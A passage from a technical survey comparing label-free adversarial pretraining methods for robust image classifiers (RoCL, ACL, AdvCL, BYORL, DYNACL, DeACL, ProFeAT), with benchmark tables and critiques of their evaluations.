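Every kind of pretraining raised robust accuracy by 2.4 to 3.8 points and roughly halved the number of fine-tuning passes (not counting the pretraining itself). Perturbing the images during pretraining helped only with Selfie, by 0.6 points. Ordinary pretraining gave better results with the other two tasks, so most of the gain seems to come from pretraining itself rather than from the perturbations.

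The adversarially pretrained weights had some robustness of their own. When Chen, Liu and colleagues froze them and trained the rest of the network with all the labels, robust accuracy was 3% to 18% with clean training images and 33% to 45% with adversarial ones. Updating the whole network on clean images erased this robustness, and robust accuracy fell to 0.00% for all three tasks.

The three tasks also left the networks with somewhat different weaknesses. Averaging the predictions of the three adversarially fine-tuned networks gave 54.64%, 3.6 points more than the best single network, but took three times the computation.

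*On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021) later compared ways of combining the two kinds of training. It confirms that plain adversarial training does better when it starts from adversarially pretrained weights. It reports the best results from keeping the self-supervised task in the training loss and using both losses to make adversarial examples. This last result disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that attacking the rotation task is optional.

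### RoCL

All these networks owed most of their robustness to labels. Kim and colleagues wanted an encoder that is already robust before anyone uses a label. Their method, robust contrastive learning (RoCL), adds the instance-wise attack to SimCLR:

1. Take a batch of 512 images and make two random views of each, $v$ and $v'$.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack $v$ for seven steps, so that the perturbed copy $v_{\text{adv}}$ no longer matches $v'$.
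3. Count both $v'$ and $v_{\text{adv}}$ as positives for $v$, and compute the contrastive loss below.
4. Add a second contrastive loss, with a weight of 1/256, that matches $v_{\text{adv}}$ to $v'$.
5. Move the weights a small step to lower the total, and continue with the next batch.

Let $s'$ be the similarity of $v$ to $v'$, $s_{\text{adv}}$ its similarity to $v_{\text{adv}}$, and $s_k$ its similarity to a view of another image. The loss in step 3 is

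$$L_{\text{RoCL}} = -\log \frac{e^{s'/\tau} + e^{s_{\text{adv}}/\tau}}{e^{s'/\tau} + e^{s_{\text{adv}}/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}} .$$

Training took 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10, or about 42 hours on two consumer graphics cards.

Because the two positives are summed inside one logarithm, a high similarity to either can make the loss small. Suppose $s' = 0.9$, $s_{\text{adv}} = 0.4$, $\tau = 0.5$, and the batch has two negatives with similarities 0.1 and 0.2. The loss is 0.28. Raising $s'$ lowers it at a rate of 0.36, and raising $s_{\text{adv}}$ lowers it at a rate of 0.13. The gradient is therefore larger for the clean view, which already matches well, than for the perturbed copy.

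To test the encoder, Kim and colleagues froze it and trained a linear layer on top with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. In the table's supervised networks, every layer was trained with the same labels. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so none had been trained against the L2 or L1 attacks. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | Where labels enter | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 16/255 | L2, 0.25 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
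|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | All layers | 81.63 | 44.50 | 14.47 | 72.26 | 59.26 | 55.74 |
| TRADES | All layers | 77.03 | 48.01 | 22.55 | 68.07 | 57.93 | 53.79 |
| RoCL | Linear layer, on clean images | 83.71 | 40.27 | 9.55 | 66.39 | 63.82 | 76.17 |
| RoCL | Linear layer, on adversarial images | 80.43 | 47.69 | 15.53 | 68.30 | 66.19 | 75.05 |

With an adversarially trained linear layer, RoCL beat supervised adversarial training by three points at the usual perturbation budget and came within a third of a point of TRADES, but TRADES was seven points ahead at a budget of 16/255. On CIFAR-100, with the linear layer again trained on all labels, RoCL had 26.27% robust accuracy, compared with 20.09% for supervised adversarial training and 17.94% for TRADES. TRADES fell to 42.71% on CIFAR-10 when it used the same strong SimCLR augmentation as RoCL, so the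 augmentation doesn't explain RoCL's result.

The second loss matters more than its weight of 1/256 suggests. In shorter runs of 500 passes, matching $v_{\text{adv}}$ to $v$ instead of $v'$ in that loss lowered robust accuracy from 36.7% to 30.0%. The reason isn't obvious, and Kim and colleagues don't explain it.

### Attacks that RoCL did not train on

Kim and colleagues take the L2 and L1 results as a sign that RoCL protects against attacks in general. In the table, RoCL beats both supervised methods by wide margins under the L1 attack and the larger L2 attack, but it trails supervised adversarial training under the smaller L2 attack.

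These leads may be due more to weak attacks than to a robust encoder. When the L2 budget doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, supervised adversarial training loses 13 points and RoCL with a clean linear layer loses only 2.6. Even a robust network should lose a good deal of accuracy when the budget doubles. The L1 attack was already doubtful, since Gupta and colleagues got much lower accuracy from ordinary SimCLR networks with a similar budget. A third test, with the Carlini and Wagner attack, left RoCL at 77.35%, almost twice its accuracy under PGD. On the robust network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD on the Carlini and Wagner loss lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount as ordinary PGD, so the Carlini and Wagner attack on RoCL most likely wasn't working properly.

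At the usual perturbation budget, increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 only lowered accuracy from 40.27% to 39.74%. This rules out too few steps as the reason the attack didn't lower accuracy further, but the attack could still have been following a poor gradient.

Pretraining with RoCL did not consistently make networks more robust than training from scratch once both had adversarial training with all labels, although Kim and colleagues write that it did. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached 40.77% robust accuracy compared with 44.50% from scratch under plain adversarial training, and 43.85% compared with 48.01% under TRADES. The pretrained ResNet-50 gained about four points with plain adversarial training and lost about eight with TRADES. Pretraining helped the ResNet-18 only when Kim and colleagues kept the contrastive loss during fine-tuning, which gave 49.66% robust and 91.34%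 clean accuracy. Keeping a self-supervised loss alongside the supervised one had also helped in the rotation experiments.

### Clean and perturbed pairs together

Jiang and colleagues designed their method, adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), mainly as a starting point for adversarial training with labels. They compared three ways to arrange the views. One perturbs both views of a pair, and another perturbs one view and leaves its partner clean. The third, called dual stream, uses a clean pair and a perturbed pair of the same image and adds their losses:

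$$L_{\text{DS}} = L_{\text{con}}(v_1, v_2) + L_{\text{con}}(v_1 + \delta_1,\; v_2 + \delta_2) .$$

They pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without labels in each of these ways, then fine-tuned the whole network with TRADES and all the labels.

| Pretraining without labels | Clean (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 79.90 | 49.36 |
| SimCLR, clean pairs | 81.57 | 49.97 |
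| ACL, both views perturbed | 78.68 | 50.12 |
| ACL, one view perturbed | 80.82 | 52.11 |
| ACL, dual stream | 82.19 | 52.82 |

Pretraining on clean pairs improved clean accuracy but hardly affected robustness. Pairs with both views perturbed barely improved robustness and lowered clean accuracy below that of a network with no pretraining. Jiang and colleagues think that matching only the hardest pairs is too difficult and makes the representations worse. The dual stream includes a clean pair, from which the encoder can learn what the image shows, and uses a perturbed pair to train robustness. Their explanation is plausible, but the dual stream also trains on four views of each image instead of two. A fair test would give the other arrangements the same amount of computation.

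Perturbing the images during pretraining clearly helped here, unlike in the earlier experiments with Rotation and Jigsaw. The dual stream's robust accuracy was 2.9 points higher than SimCLR's. It also exceeded the 49.83% that adversarial pretraining with Selfie reached under the same fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100, with all labels used in fine-tuning, pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.07% to 28.33%. The larger WideResNet-34-10 gained less on CIFAR-10, from 55.46% to 56.72%.

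After one pass of adversarial fine-tuning with all labels, the pretrained network reached 47.38% accuracy on held-out images. A network that started from random weights needed 74 more passes to reach the same accuracy.

### Why clean and perturbed images get separate normalisation

Mixing clean and perturbed images causes trouble in a part of the network called batch normalisation. This layer puts the values in each channel on a common scale. If $h$ is a value, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its channel over the batch, the layer outputs

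$$\gamma \, \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + b ,$$

where training sets $\gamma$ and $b$. At test time, the layer uses averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that it stored during training.

The perturbations barely change the pixels, but they can considerably change the values deeper in the network. Suppose a channel averages 0 on clean images and 2 on perturbed ones. In a mixed batch, $\mu$ is 1, so after subtraction the clean values centre on −1 and the perturbed ones on +1, and the following layers have to handle both. If each group is normalised with its own mean, both centre on 0. ACL therefore keeps two sets of $\mu$, $\sigma$, $\gamma$ and $b$, one for clean images and one for perturbed images, and shares all other weights. Earlier work on supervised learning had suggested the same remedy.

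Using two sets instead of one raised the dual stream's robust accuracy from 40.10% to 52.82% after TRADES fine-tuning with all labels. The single-set result was nine points below that of a network without any pretraining. For the version that perturbs one view, the second set raised accuracy from 35.60% to 52.11%.

Fine-tuning and testing use only one of the sets. The choice of starting set hardly matters if the whole network then goes through adversarial training, where starting from the clean set gave 52.36%. It matters much more if the encoder is frozen. Jiang and colleagues trained a linear layer with labels on a frozen dual-stream encoder, using each set in turn.

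| Normalisation set | Linear layer trained on | Clean (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean images | 91.02 | 0.20 |
| Clean | Adversarial images | 82.63 | 0.28 |
| Perturbed | Clean images | 79.76 | 30.31 |
| Perturbed | Adversarial images | 74.22 | 44.22 |

The filters that process the image are the same in all four rows. The encoder is accurate but about as fragile as ordinary SimCLR with the clean set, and robust but less accurate with the perturbed set. Anyone who publishes or reuses the encoder therefore has to specify which set goes with it.

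### Perturbing the whole photograph

Both RoCL and ACL do much better when the linear layer is also trained adversarially. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced AdvCL to spare users that extra computation. It is meant to produce an encoder that stays robust with an ordinary linear layer trained on clean images. AdvCL changes both the views and the loss.

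AdvCL's four versions of an image are the perturbed photograph, two clean random views and a copy with only fine detail. To make that copy, AdvCL uses a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, which expresses the image as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine. It sets the broad patterns to zero and turns the rest back into an image:

$$x_{\text{h}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(m \odot \mathcal{F}(x)\big) ,$$

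where $m$ is 0 for patterns within a distance of 8 from the centre of the spectrum and 1 for the others. Fan and colleagues chose this view because fine detail helps networks classify new images, and because attackers mostly alter fine detail.

The contrastive loss has a separate logarithm for each pair among the four versions, so a clean view that matches well can't make up for a perturbed copy that matches poorly. With the similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 from the RoCL example, this loss pulls on the perturbed copy about nine times as strongly as RoCL's does.

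The second change addresses a mismatch between the two stages. Contrastive pretraining separates individual images, while the later task is to separate classes. AdvCL creates rough substitutes for the classes without using CIFAR labels:

1. Run the training images through another encoder, which SimCLR has pretrained on ImageNet without labels.
2. Sort the resulting representations into $K$ clusters, and use the number of an image's cluster as its pseudo-label.
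3. During pretraining, add the loss of supervised adversarial training on these pseudo-labels.

The final version does this for 2, 10, 50, 100 and 500 clusters at once, with a separate output layer for each, and averages the losses.

Fan and colleagues then used all the CIFAR-10 labels, either to train a linear layer on clean images or to fine-tune the whole ResNet-18 adversarially. They tested against PGD and AutoAttack. "Supervised" in the table means that the encoder itself was trained adversarially with labels.

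| Pretraining | Use of labels after pretraining | Clean (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Linear layer, clean images | 79.77 | 44.40 | 42.22 |
| ACL | Linear layer, clean images | 77.88 | 42.87 | 39.13 |
| AdvCL | Linear layer, clean images | 80.85 | 50.45 | 42.57 |
| Supervised | Whole network, adversarial | 79.86 | 49.89 | 46.19 |
| ACL | Whole network, adversarial | 82.19 | 52.82 | 49.27 |
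| AdvCL | Whole network, adversarial | 83.62 | 52.77 | 49.77 |

With a frozen encoder and a linear layer trained on clean images, AdvCL beat the supervised encoder by six points under PGD and by a third of a point under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack margin is more reliable, and it still means that pretraining without CIFAR labels matched pretraining with all of them. Training the linear layer adversarially added only 1.6 points under PGD, so AdvCL largely met its aim. After adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network, AdvCL and ACL were about equally robust.

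The figure for ACL with a clean linear layer is puzzling because it differs by about 13 points from the 30.31% that Jiang and colleagues had reported for the same kind of test. That gap is larger than most of the differences between methods.

AdvCL's ablations compare the effects of its changes, again using a clean linear layer and all labels. With four views and the perturbations on the cropped and recoloured copies, accuracy under PGD was 43.51%. With three views and the perturbation on the whole photograph, it was 50.19%, possibly because the test also attacks whole photographs. Adding the fine-detail view, which the paper presents as one of its main ideas, raised accuracy only to 50.45%.

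AdvCL scored 48.89% without the cluster labels, so the labels contributed about 1.6 points. This gain doesn't depend on the additional ImageNet images. Ten clusters from a SimCLR encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10 alone gave 50.10%, compared with 50.12% for ten clusters from the ImageNet encoder. The number of clusters also doesn't have to equal the true number of classes, since two clusters gave 50.09%.

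### Training without negatives

RoCL, ACL and AdvCL all compare each image with the others in its batch. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* (Gowal, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduced BYORL, a robust version of BYOL. BYOL needs no negatives, so it doesn't require especially large batches.

In BYOL, the main network sees one view $v$ and has to predict $z'$, the output of its slowly changing copy (the target network) for the other view. BYORL attacks $v$ before the main network sees it. If $q(v)$ is the main network's prediction, the loss is

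$$\max_{\delta} \; \Big[ 2 - 2\cos\big(q(v + \delta),\, z'\big) \Big] .$$

The attack takes 40 PGD steps to make the prediction as wrong as possible, and training changes the main network to make it right again. The two views then swap roles. After each update, the target network's weights $\xi$ move slightly towards the main network's weights $\theta$:

$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi + (1 - m)\,\theta ,$$

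with $m$ starting at 0.996 and rising to 1.

Two variations worked less well. Attacking through the target network made training less stable, because the main network then received only clean images and its batch normalisation did not fit perturbed ones. Adding a requirement that the main network give the same output for the clean and perturbed copies of $v$ made collapse more likely. A network that gives every image the same output is immune to any attack, so this requirement favours the collapsed solution that BYOL has to avoid.

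Gowal, Huang and colleagues tested BYORL with a strong combination of attacks, including three runs of the kind used in AutoAttack. Their best results are for an L2 budget of 128/255, or about 0.5. They pretrained a wide ResNet-34 on the CIFAR-10 images and 500,000 other small photographs, all without labels, then trained a linear layer with all the CIFAR-10 labels. Robust accuracy was 77.61%, and clean accuracy was 93.01%. The best earlier robust accuracy they cite is 72.91%, for a network trained with all labels. An ordinary BYOL encoder had at most 0.05% under the same attack. Under L-infinity attacks at 8/255, BYORL scored a few points below supervised adversarial training when all labels were available.

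Adversarially training the linear layer added little robust accuracy under the L2 attack. Robust accuracy was still 77.09% with a layer trained on clean images. Under the L-infinity attack, the same change of layer made a difference of 7 points for RoCL and 14 for ACL. The experiments also differ in norm, network and extra images, so we can't tell from this comparison whether BYOL's training method explains the smaller difference.

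### With 500 labels

Pretraining has most to offer when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues tested this by combining ACL with pseudo-labels, in the manner of UAT++:

1. Pretrain with the dual stream on all CIFAR-10 training images, without labels.
2. Fine-tune the result in the ordinary way on the few labelled images, and use it to give pseudo-labels to the rest.
3. Return to the pretrained weights from step 1, and train them adversarially on all images with their true labels or pseudo-labels.

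The table compares ACL with UAT++, which uses no pretraining, and with the same procedure after adversarial Selfie pretraining. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255, in per cent.

| Share of training images with true labels | UAT++ | Selfie | ACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.79 / 50.43 | 72.16 / 50.37 | 76.66 / 51.09 |
| 1% | 41.88 / 30.46 | 53.54 / 37.75 | 75.66 / 50.67 |

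With 10% of the labels, the three methods were within a point of each other in robustness. With 1%, or about 500 labelled images, UAT++ lost 20 points and ACL lost less than half a point.

The quality of the pseudo-labels explains most of this. With 1% of the labels, 86.73% of ACL's pseudo-labels were correct, compared with 46.75% for Selfie and 37.67% for UAT++. A network can't learn the right classes through adversarial training if most of its labels are wrong. But accurate pseudo-labels require only good representations of clean images, which ordinary SimCLR also provides. Jiang and colleagues did not run the procedure with SimCLR in step 1, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the 20-point advantage depends on the perturbations.

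BYORL needs no pseudo-labels, because the few true labels only have to train a linear layer. Pretrained on CIFAR-10 alone and given 500 labels for that layer, it reached 65.43% robust accuracy at the L2 budget of 128/255, compared with 69.24% for an earlier network trained with all 50,000 labels. With the 500,000 extra unlabelled images and a larger network, it reached 75.50% with 500 labels, two points less than with all 50,000. In their experiments, Gowal, Huang and colleagues found BYORL with 500 labels at least as robust as pseudo-labelling with 5,000 to 10,000. But they trained the classifier that produced the pseudo-labels only on the labelled images. ACL's results suggest that pretraining this classifier would have made pseudo-labelling much more competitive.

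## Why did training without labels give less robustness, and what narrowed the gap?

Most early studies of robust pretraining measured robustness with PGD attacks. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) retested the main methods with AutoAttack, and supervised adversarial training scored well above them. Each encoder in the table is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a linear layer trained on clean labelled images.

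| Training of the encoder | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised adversarial training | 84.35 | 46.23 |
| ACL | 79.32 | 37.62 |
| AdvCL | 73.23 | 37.46 |
| RoCL | 77.90 | 26.12 |

The best of the three label-free methods trails training with labels by 8.6 points in robustness. For ordinary training, Luo and colleagues cite a gap of less than one point in clean accuracy, so the lack of labels seems to reduce robustness in particular.

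RoCL's figure is far below the 40.27% that Kim and colleagues reported under PGD. A poorer training run may explain part of the difference, since its clean accuracy is also lower than theirs, at 77.90% compared with 83.71%. The change of attack probably explains most of it. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists a RoCL encoder with 39.54% accuracy under PGD but only 23.38% under AutoAttack.

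Luo and colleagues' figure for AdvCL may be too low, since it is five points below Fan and colleagues' result. Luo and colleagues took the cluster labels from a CIFAR-10 encoder instead of an ImageNet one, but that choice had hardly mattered in the original tests, so something else may have lowered the figure. One possible cause is the length of training, since *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (Yu, Lou and colleagues, 2022) found that AdvCL did worse after 1,000 passes than after 400.

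### Strong augmentation helps learning and harms robustness

Luo and colleagues attribute the lower robustness to the strong cropping and recolouring in these methods, which came from SimCLR. Contrastive learning needs strong augmentation because it has no labels to group images of different cats. A tight crop of one cat can look much like a tight crop of another, so training the encoder to give views of the same photograph similar representations also makes the representations of the two cats more similar. With mild augmentation, fewer views of different cats look alike, and clean accuracy falls.

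But strong augmentation also makes the training images less like the test images, so robustness learned on the training images may not carry over to the test images. Luo and colleagues measured this shift with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of images within each of two sets with the average similarity between the sets. The discrepancy between augmented training images and unaltered test images was six times as large with contrastive augmentation as with the small shifts and mirroring used in supervised adversarial training.

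Strong augmentation can also make classes overlap, although unaltered CIFAR-10 images of different classes are more than 16/255 apart. When Luo and colleagues made 50 random views of each training image, the smallest distance between classes dropped almost to zero. They suspect the cause is images with plain black or white areas, since tight crops of a bird and a cat can both be solid white, and no classifier can tell such views apart. However, a single such pair can bring the minimum to zero, so this measurement doesn't show how common the overlap is. The other part of the diagnosis, the shift away from the test images, has better support.

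A test of this diagnosis varied the strength of augmentation, $s$, in ACL. The smallest crop covers a share $1 - 0.9s$ of the image. At $s = 1$, that share is 10% and the colour changes are at full strength. At $s = 0$, the only change is mirroring. Weaker augmentation improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. A strength of about 0.5 was a reasonable compromise. It gave 41.79% accuracy under AutoAttack, closing about half the gap to supervised training.

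Luo and colleagues add a theorem that the loss on test images is at most a robust loss on augmented images plus a term that grows with the distance between the two sets. They conclude that a large distance guarantees poor test performance. This doesn't follow, because the loss can be low even when its upper limit is high, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### Reducing the augmentation during training

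Since no fixed strength was good enough, Luo and colleagues start with strong augmentation, so that the encoder learns what the images show, and then weaken it step by step. They call the method DYNACL. In pass $t$ of $T$, the strength is

$$s(t) = 1 - \left\lfloor \frac{t}{K} \right\rfloor \cdot \frac{K}{T} ,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ rounds down. With $T = 1000$ and $K = 50$, the strength falls by 0.05 every 50 passes and ends at 0.05, when the smallest crop covers 95.5% of the image.

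DYNACL keeps ACL's clean and perturbed pairs but gradually shifts the weight between their losses:

$$L(t) = \big(1 - w(t)\big)\, L_{\text{clean}} + \big(1 + w(t)\big)\, L_{\text{adv}} , \qquad w(t) = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(1 - s(t)\big) .$$

The two losses count equally at the start. By the end, the adversarial one counts about four and a half times as much.

An extended version, DYNACL++, adds a short stage that prepares the encoder for separating classes rather than single images:

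1. Compute the representations of the training images with the clean set of normalisation values, sort them into clusters, and use the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels.
2. Switch to the perturbed set, freeze the encoder, and train a linear layer to predict the pseudo-labels for 10 passes.
3. Train the whole network on the pseudo-labels with TRADES for 25 passes.

The table shows what each part contributes on CIFAR-10, again with a linear layer trained on clean images.

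| Schedule | Pseudo-label stage | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (plain ACL) | No | 79.32 | 37.62 |
| No | Yes | 77.40 | 43.24 |
| Yes (DYNACL) | No | 77.41 | 45.04 |
| Yes (DYNACL++) | Yes | 79.81 | 46.46 |

The schedule alone adds 7.4 points and the pseudo-label stage alone adds 5.6, but together they add only 8.8, so they seem to correct some of the same weakness. The schedule changes the augmentation and also shifts the weights. Without the shift in weights, DYNACL++ reached 44.81%, so the shift accounts for about half of the 3.2 points that the schedule adds to the pseudo-label stage.

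DYNACL also uses a slowly changing copy of the network, an idea taken from BYOL. A version without the copy still reached 45.02%, so the copy isn't the source of DYNACL's robustness. The extra stages add little training time. DYNACL++ took 30.3 hours on one consumer graphics card, compared with 32.7 for ACL and 105 for AdvCL. DYNACL also showed no robust overfitting, as its robust accuracy was still rising after 2,000 passes.

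DYNACL++ is fairly described as about equal to supervised adversarial training, although Luo and colleagues present it as the first label-free method to do better. Its lead in robust accuracy is 23 test images out of 10,000, and its clean accuracy is 4.5 points lower. The supervised baseline also uses plain adversarial training, while DYNACL++ uses TRADES in its last stage. *ProFeAT* (Addepalli, Dey and Babu, 2024) reports 47.60% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and labels.

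### Where the gain shrinks and where it grows

The size of the gain depends on how many labels are available and which layers are trained on them. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 after using all the labels either to train a linear layer or to adversarially train the whole network.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10, linear, clean images | CIFAR-10, linear, adversarial images | CIFAR-10, whole network | CIFAR-100, linear, clean images | STL-10, linear, clean images |
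|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 46.23 | 47.00 | 48.96 | 23.27 | 29.21 |
| RoCL | 26.12 | 29.69 | 45.02 | 8.72 | 26.51 |
| ACL | 37.62 | 40.91 | 49.46 | 15.68 | 33.24 |
| AdvCL | 37.46 | 37.28 | 48.58 | 15.45 | 45.26 |
| DYNACL | 45.04 | 45.72 | 50.54 | 19.25 | 46.59 |
| DYNACL++ | 46.46 | 47.95 | 50.31 | 20.05 | 47.21 |

When the whole network is fine-tuned with labels, DYNACL's lead over ACL shrinks from 7.4 points to 1.1, and its lead over the supervised encoder is 1.6. Anyone who has all the CIFAR-10 labels therefore gains little from choosing the better pretraining method. The lead over supervised training also depends on the baseline. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compare with a supervised network that scores 46.19% in this test, which is almost three points below the one in the table, a larger difference than DYNACL's 1.6-point lead.

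*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) also reports a smaller gap when the later training is adversarial. On CIFAR-10, the supervised encoder led the contrastive one by 42.9% to 39.3% when the later training used clean images, and by 48.4% to 46.2% when it was adversarial.

With a frozen encoder and all the labels, supervised training is still three points ahead of DYNACL++ in robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, but it is 18 points behind on STL-10. STL-10 has few labels, and the supervised network classified only 49.38% of clean test images correctly, compared with 70.93% for DYNACL++. This low clean accuracy limits how robust the supervised network can be. Most of DYNACL++'s lead on STL-10 doesn't depend on DYNACL's schedule, since AdvCL reached 45.26% robust accuracy without it.

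Pretraining also keeps its advantage under AutoAttack when CIFAR-10 labels are scarce. With true labels for 1% of the images and pseudo-labels for the rest, ACL reached 45.65% accuracy and DYNACL++ 46.95%. With true labels for 10%, they reached 45.47% and 48.56%.

### When a perturbed view resembles the wrong image

Yu and colleagues attribute the problem to the contrastive loss. One part of the loss pulls a clean view towards its perturbed copy, which the attack has moved towards the wrong image. Another part pushes the clean view away from that wrong image. They call this conflict "identity confusion" and propose two remedies.

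One remedy treats the perturbed copy as a weak positive. The loss still brings the two vectors together, but the perturbed one does most of the moving. If $z$ is the clean vector and $z'$ the perturbed one, the similarity becomes

$$\mathrm{sim}_\alpha(z, z') = \alpha\, \mathrm{sim}(z \to z') + (1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{sim}(z' \to z) ,$$

where the arrow means that only the vector before it moves. The value of the similarity is the same for every $\alpha$, and only the gradient changes. At $\alpha = 0.5$, both vectors move equally, as in the usual loss. At $\alpha = 0$, the clean vector stays where it is.

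In their tests, values of $\alpha$ below 0.5 worked better than 0.5, but results began to worsen below 0.2. At $\alpha = 1$, where clean vectors move towards perturbed ones, the encoder collapsed and gave every image the same representation. This fits their explanation that perturbed copies pull clean views towards the wrong images. The full method raises $\alpha$ towards 0.5 during training as the perturbed copies come closer to their own images.

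The other remedy treats perturbed views as hard negatives for the images they have come to resemble. It multiplies each negative's term in the loss by $e^{\mathrm{sim}/\tau}$. At a temperature of 0.5, a negative with a similarity of 0.6 counts 2.2 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.2 in the ordinary loss, and about five times as much with the extra weight. The weight would also push two images of cats apart more strongly, so the method subtracts an estimate of how much such false negatives contribute.

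The two remedies together raised RoCL's accuracy under PGD from 38.98% to 42.96%, and AdvCL's from 51.00% to 52.65%, with a frozen encoder and a linear layer trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy rose by about two points for both. After adversarial training of the whole network, the gains were 2.4 points for RoCL and 0.4 for AdvCL.

In a basic version with two clean views and one perturbed image, the remedies raised accuracy under PGD from 50.27% to 51.31% while increasing the time per pass only from 96 to 101 seconds. AdvCL reached 51.00% but took 182 seconds per pass. These results rest on 20-step PGD, which overstated RoCL's robustness by 16 points in tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, so the gains of one to four points could be quite different under AutoAttack.

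### Learning the images first and robustness second

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues avoid the conflict by splitting the work into two stages. Their method, DeACL, first trains an ordinary encoder with SimCLR. This encoder becomes a fixed teacher. A second encoder, the student, then learns by distillation to match the teacher's representations while resisting attack. If $f$ is the student and $z_T$ the teacher's vector for image $x$, the student minimises

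$$-\cos\big(f(x),\, z_T\big) \;-\; 2 \cos\big(f(x'),\, f(x)\big) .$$

The first term trains the student to represent what the image shows, and the second keeps its output stable when the image is perturbed. Five PGD steps produce the perturbed image $x'$ by pushing the student's vector away from the teacher's. The loss resembles that of TRADES, with the teacher's vector in place of the label.

Contrastive learning followed by adversarial training can be faster than doing both at once. Suppose contrastive learning needs 10 times as many steps as supervised training, and attacks make each step take 7 times as long. Combining them would take 70 times as long as ordinary supervised training, while running them in sequence would take about 17 times as long. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report training times on one graphics card of 0.45 days for the two-stage DeACL, 2.65 for ACL, 3.18 for RoCL and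 12.60 for AdvCL.

On CIFAR-10, DeACL reached 45.31% accuracy under AutoAttack with a linear layer trained on clean images. Addepalli and colleagues reran it with their own teacher and got 48.15%, slightly more than TRADES trained with labels. Its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 80.05% compared with 83.74% for TRADES.

Splitting the work also lets researchers change one setting of the adversarial stage at a time.

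| Change to DeACL's second stage | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.17 | 45.31 |
| Strong augmentation for the clean images | 74.85 | 34.47 |
| Strong augmentation for the perturbed images | 79.93 | 7.62 |
| Strong augmentation for both | 48.12 | 6.93 |
| Weight decay of 0.000001 instead of 0.0005 | 81.88 | 34.77 |
| Extra contrastive term | 72.19 | 34.18 |
| Extra projection head | 78.80 | 42.48 |

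The augmentation results support the diagnosis that Luo and colleagues reached with a different method. Weight decay may be a second cause. RoCL and ACL both use the tiny value in the table, which lowered DeACL's score by 10.5 points, more than the gap between ACL and supervised training. Apart from its changes to augmentation, DYNACL largely follows ACL's recipe, so its gain probably doesn't come from weight decay. But with the larger value, ACL might have trailed supervised training by much less.

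### The gap in larger networks

Addepalli and colleagues repeated the comparison on the larger WideResNet-34-10 and found that training without labels again gave less robustness than training with labels. Their method, ProFeAT, closed the gap. All the figures are for CIFAR-10 with a linear layer trained on clean images.

| Training of the encoder | Clean (%) | PGD, 8/255 (%) | AutoAttack, 8/255 (%) |
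|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, with labels | 85.50 | 54.29 | 51.59 |
| DYNACL++ | 80.97 | 48.28 | 45.50 |
| DeACL | 83.83 | 57.09 | 48.85 |
| ProFeAT | 87.62 | 54.50 | 51.95 |

TRADES gained four points from the larger network and DeACL gained less than one, while DYNACL++ did no better on it than on a ResNet-18. DeACL leads TRADES by almost three points under PGD but trails it by almost three under AutoAttack. Addepalli and colleagues interpret such a large difference between results under the two attacks as a sign of gradient masking.

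ProFeAT attributes DeACL's shortfall to a mismatch between teacher and student. The teacher has learned to tell individual images apart, and a student that copies it closely inherits representations suited to that task rather than to separating classes. ProFeAT adds the teacher's trained projection head to both networks and keeps it frozen, so the student can match the teacher after the head while its own representation before the head differs. Training was unstable when the matching term was applied only after the head and the robustness term only before it, so ProFeAT applies both terms in both places.

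In a test on CIFAR-100, adding even an untrained projection head to this kind of distillation raised clean accuracy from 50.71% to 57.51%, while robust accuracy fell slightly, from 24.63% to 24.10%. The head alone therefore improves image recognition but not resistance to attacks. Adding a projection head to DeACL had lowered both clean and robust accuracy, so the head's effect depends on the rest of the method.

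ProFeAT gives strongly augmented images to the student and mildly augmented ones to the teacher, and Addepalli and colleagues consider the variety an advantage. Their strong augmentation is of a different kind from SimCLR's, which may be why it doesn't cause the collapse in robustness seen in DeACL.

ProFeAT beats TRADES by only about a third of a percentage point under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is two points higher. On CIFAR-100, ProFeAT scores 26.81% and TRADES 25.72%. These averages over three runs are the best evidence here that an encoder trained without labels can match supervised adversarial training, provided the last layer is trained with labels.

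### Similar representations from different training methods

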